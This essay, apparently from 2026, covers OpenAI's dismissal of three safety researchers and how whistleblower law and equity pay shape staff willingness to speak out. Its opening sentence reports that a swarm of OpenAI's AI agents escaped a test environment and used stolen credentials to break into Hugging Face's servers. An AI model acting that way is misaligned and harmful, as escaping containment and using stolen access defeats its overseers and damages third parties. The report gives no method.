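In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, an AI testing organisation, to investigate. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang had helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

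OpenAI said it fired the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later it called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

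According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that she had been given that access for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior staff supported this work and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

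If their account is complete, dismissal was very harsh, but OpenAI may have evidence it has not published. Outsiders can't tell whether the account is complete, partly because the details are confidential.

The law would probably not have helped the fired employees much. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, as saying that California generally protects whistleblowers from dismissal only if they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. It does not protect them for telling a private safety group or a newspaper, and Bullock thought it probably shouldn't. Bullock reserved judgement on whether the firings were right.

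Former employees can't be fired, so the danger for them is a lawsuit, but they can still learn from these cases how strictly OpenAI reads its rules. In the spring of 2024, the company had also fired two safety researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

The three did not mention equity in their letter. They would have had good reason to if they thought OpenAI was about to cancel their vested units, especially since employees could once lose vested equity if the company fired them for breaching confidentiality. They also published four pages of criticism within about a week of the first reports of their departure. An employee who signed the standard exit papers in early 2024 would have put their units at risk by doing that. OpenAI's concessions seem to have held in this respect.

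The firings may matter more for people who still work at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They had an obvious interest in this argument, and it is hard to tell how many of their former colleagues agreed. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees, about a tenth of a workforce of roughly 4,000, had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. So at least before the firings, many staff were willing to publicly take a position on AI development. If some have since become afraid, their silence is harder to interpret, as the silence of former staff was before May 2024.

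### Stock pay and limits on selling

Employees whom OpenAI dismisses lose their future equity, which has become very valuable. Fore compares OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock per employee with an inflation-adjusted figure of about $250,000 at Google before it went public. Quartz traces OpenAI's figure to projections the company shared with investors, and puts the cost of this stock at about half of OpenAI's annual revenue. This average probably overstates what a typical employee got, since a few highly paid researchers can raise it considerably.

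Unvested equity can influence OpenAI employees even without a gag clause. Someone with two years left on a grant that pays $1.5 million a year would give up $3 million by resigning. That person might well stay and raise concerns internally, or decide the concerns were not so serious after all.

Resigning is therefore costly in a way that criticising OpenAI afterwards is not, so an outsider might treat resignation as the new signal. But the cost depends on where the person goes next. Someone who moves to a rival can expect another large equity grant, while someone who joins a charity or founds a small nonprofit, as Kokotajlo did, usually can't. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike both moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Fortune (2024) described Schulman's move as a way to focus more on safe AI.

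High pay can also make people freer to leave. An employee who has already sold a few million dollars of stock can afford to lose the next few million and to hire a lawyer. OpenAI has ended its six-month wait for new employees' equity to start vesting, so someone who left it today after four months, as Coxon left Anthropic, would probably keep some equity and become a shareholder. Leaving early would cost that person less, so it would be a weaker signal.

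Much of this wealth is still hard to turn into cash. Ho said he could not legally sell his shares until OpenAI had gone public and its lockup (a period after the listing when existing holders may not sell) had ended. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Until they can sell on an open market, cautious former employees with most of their savings in OpenAI might still prefer not to annoy the company, because it arranges the sales. After a listing and a lockup, they could sell through an ordinary broker without asking OpenAI.
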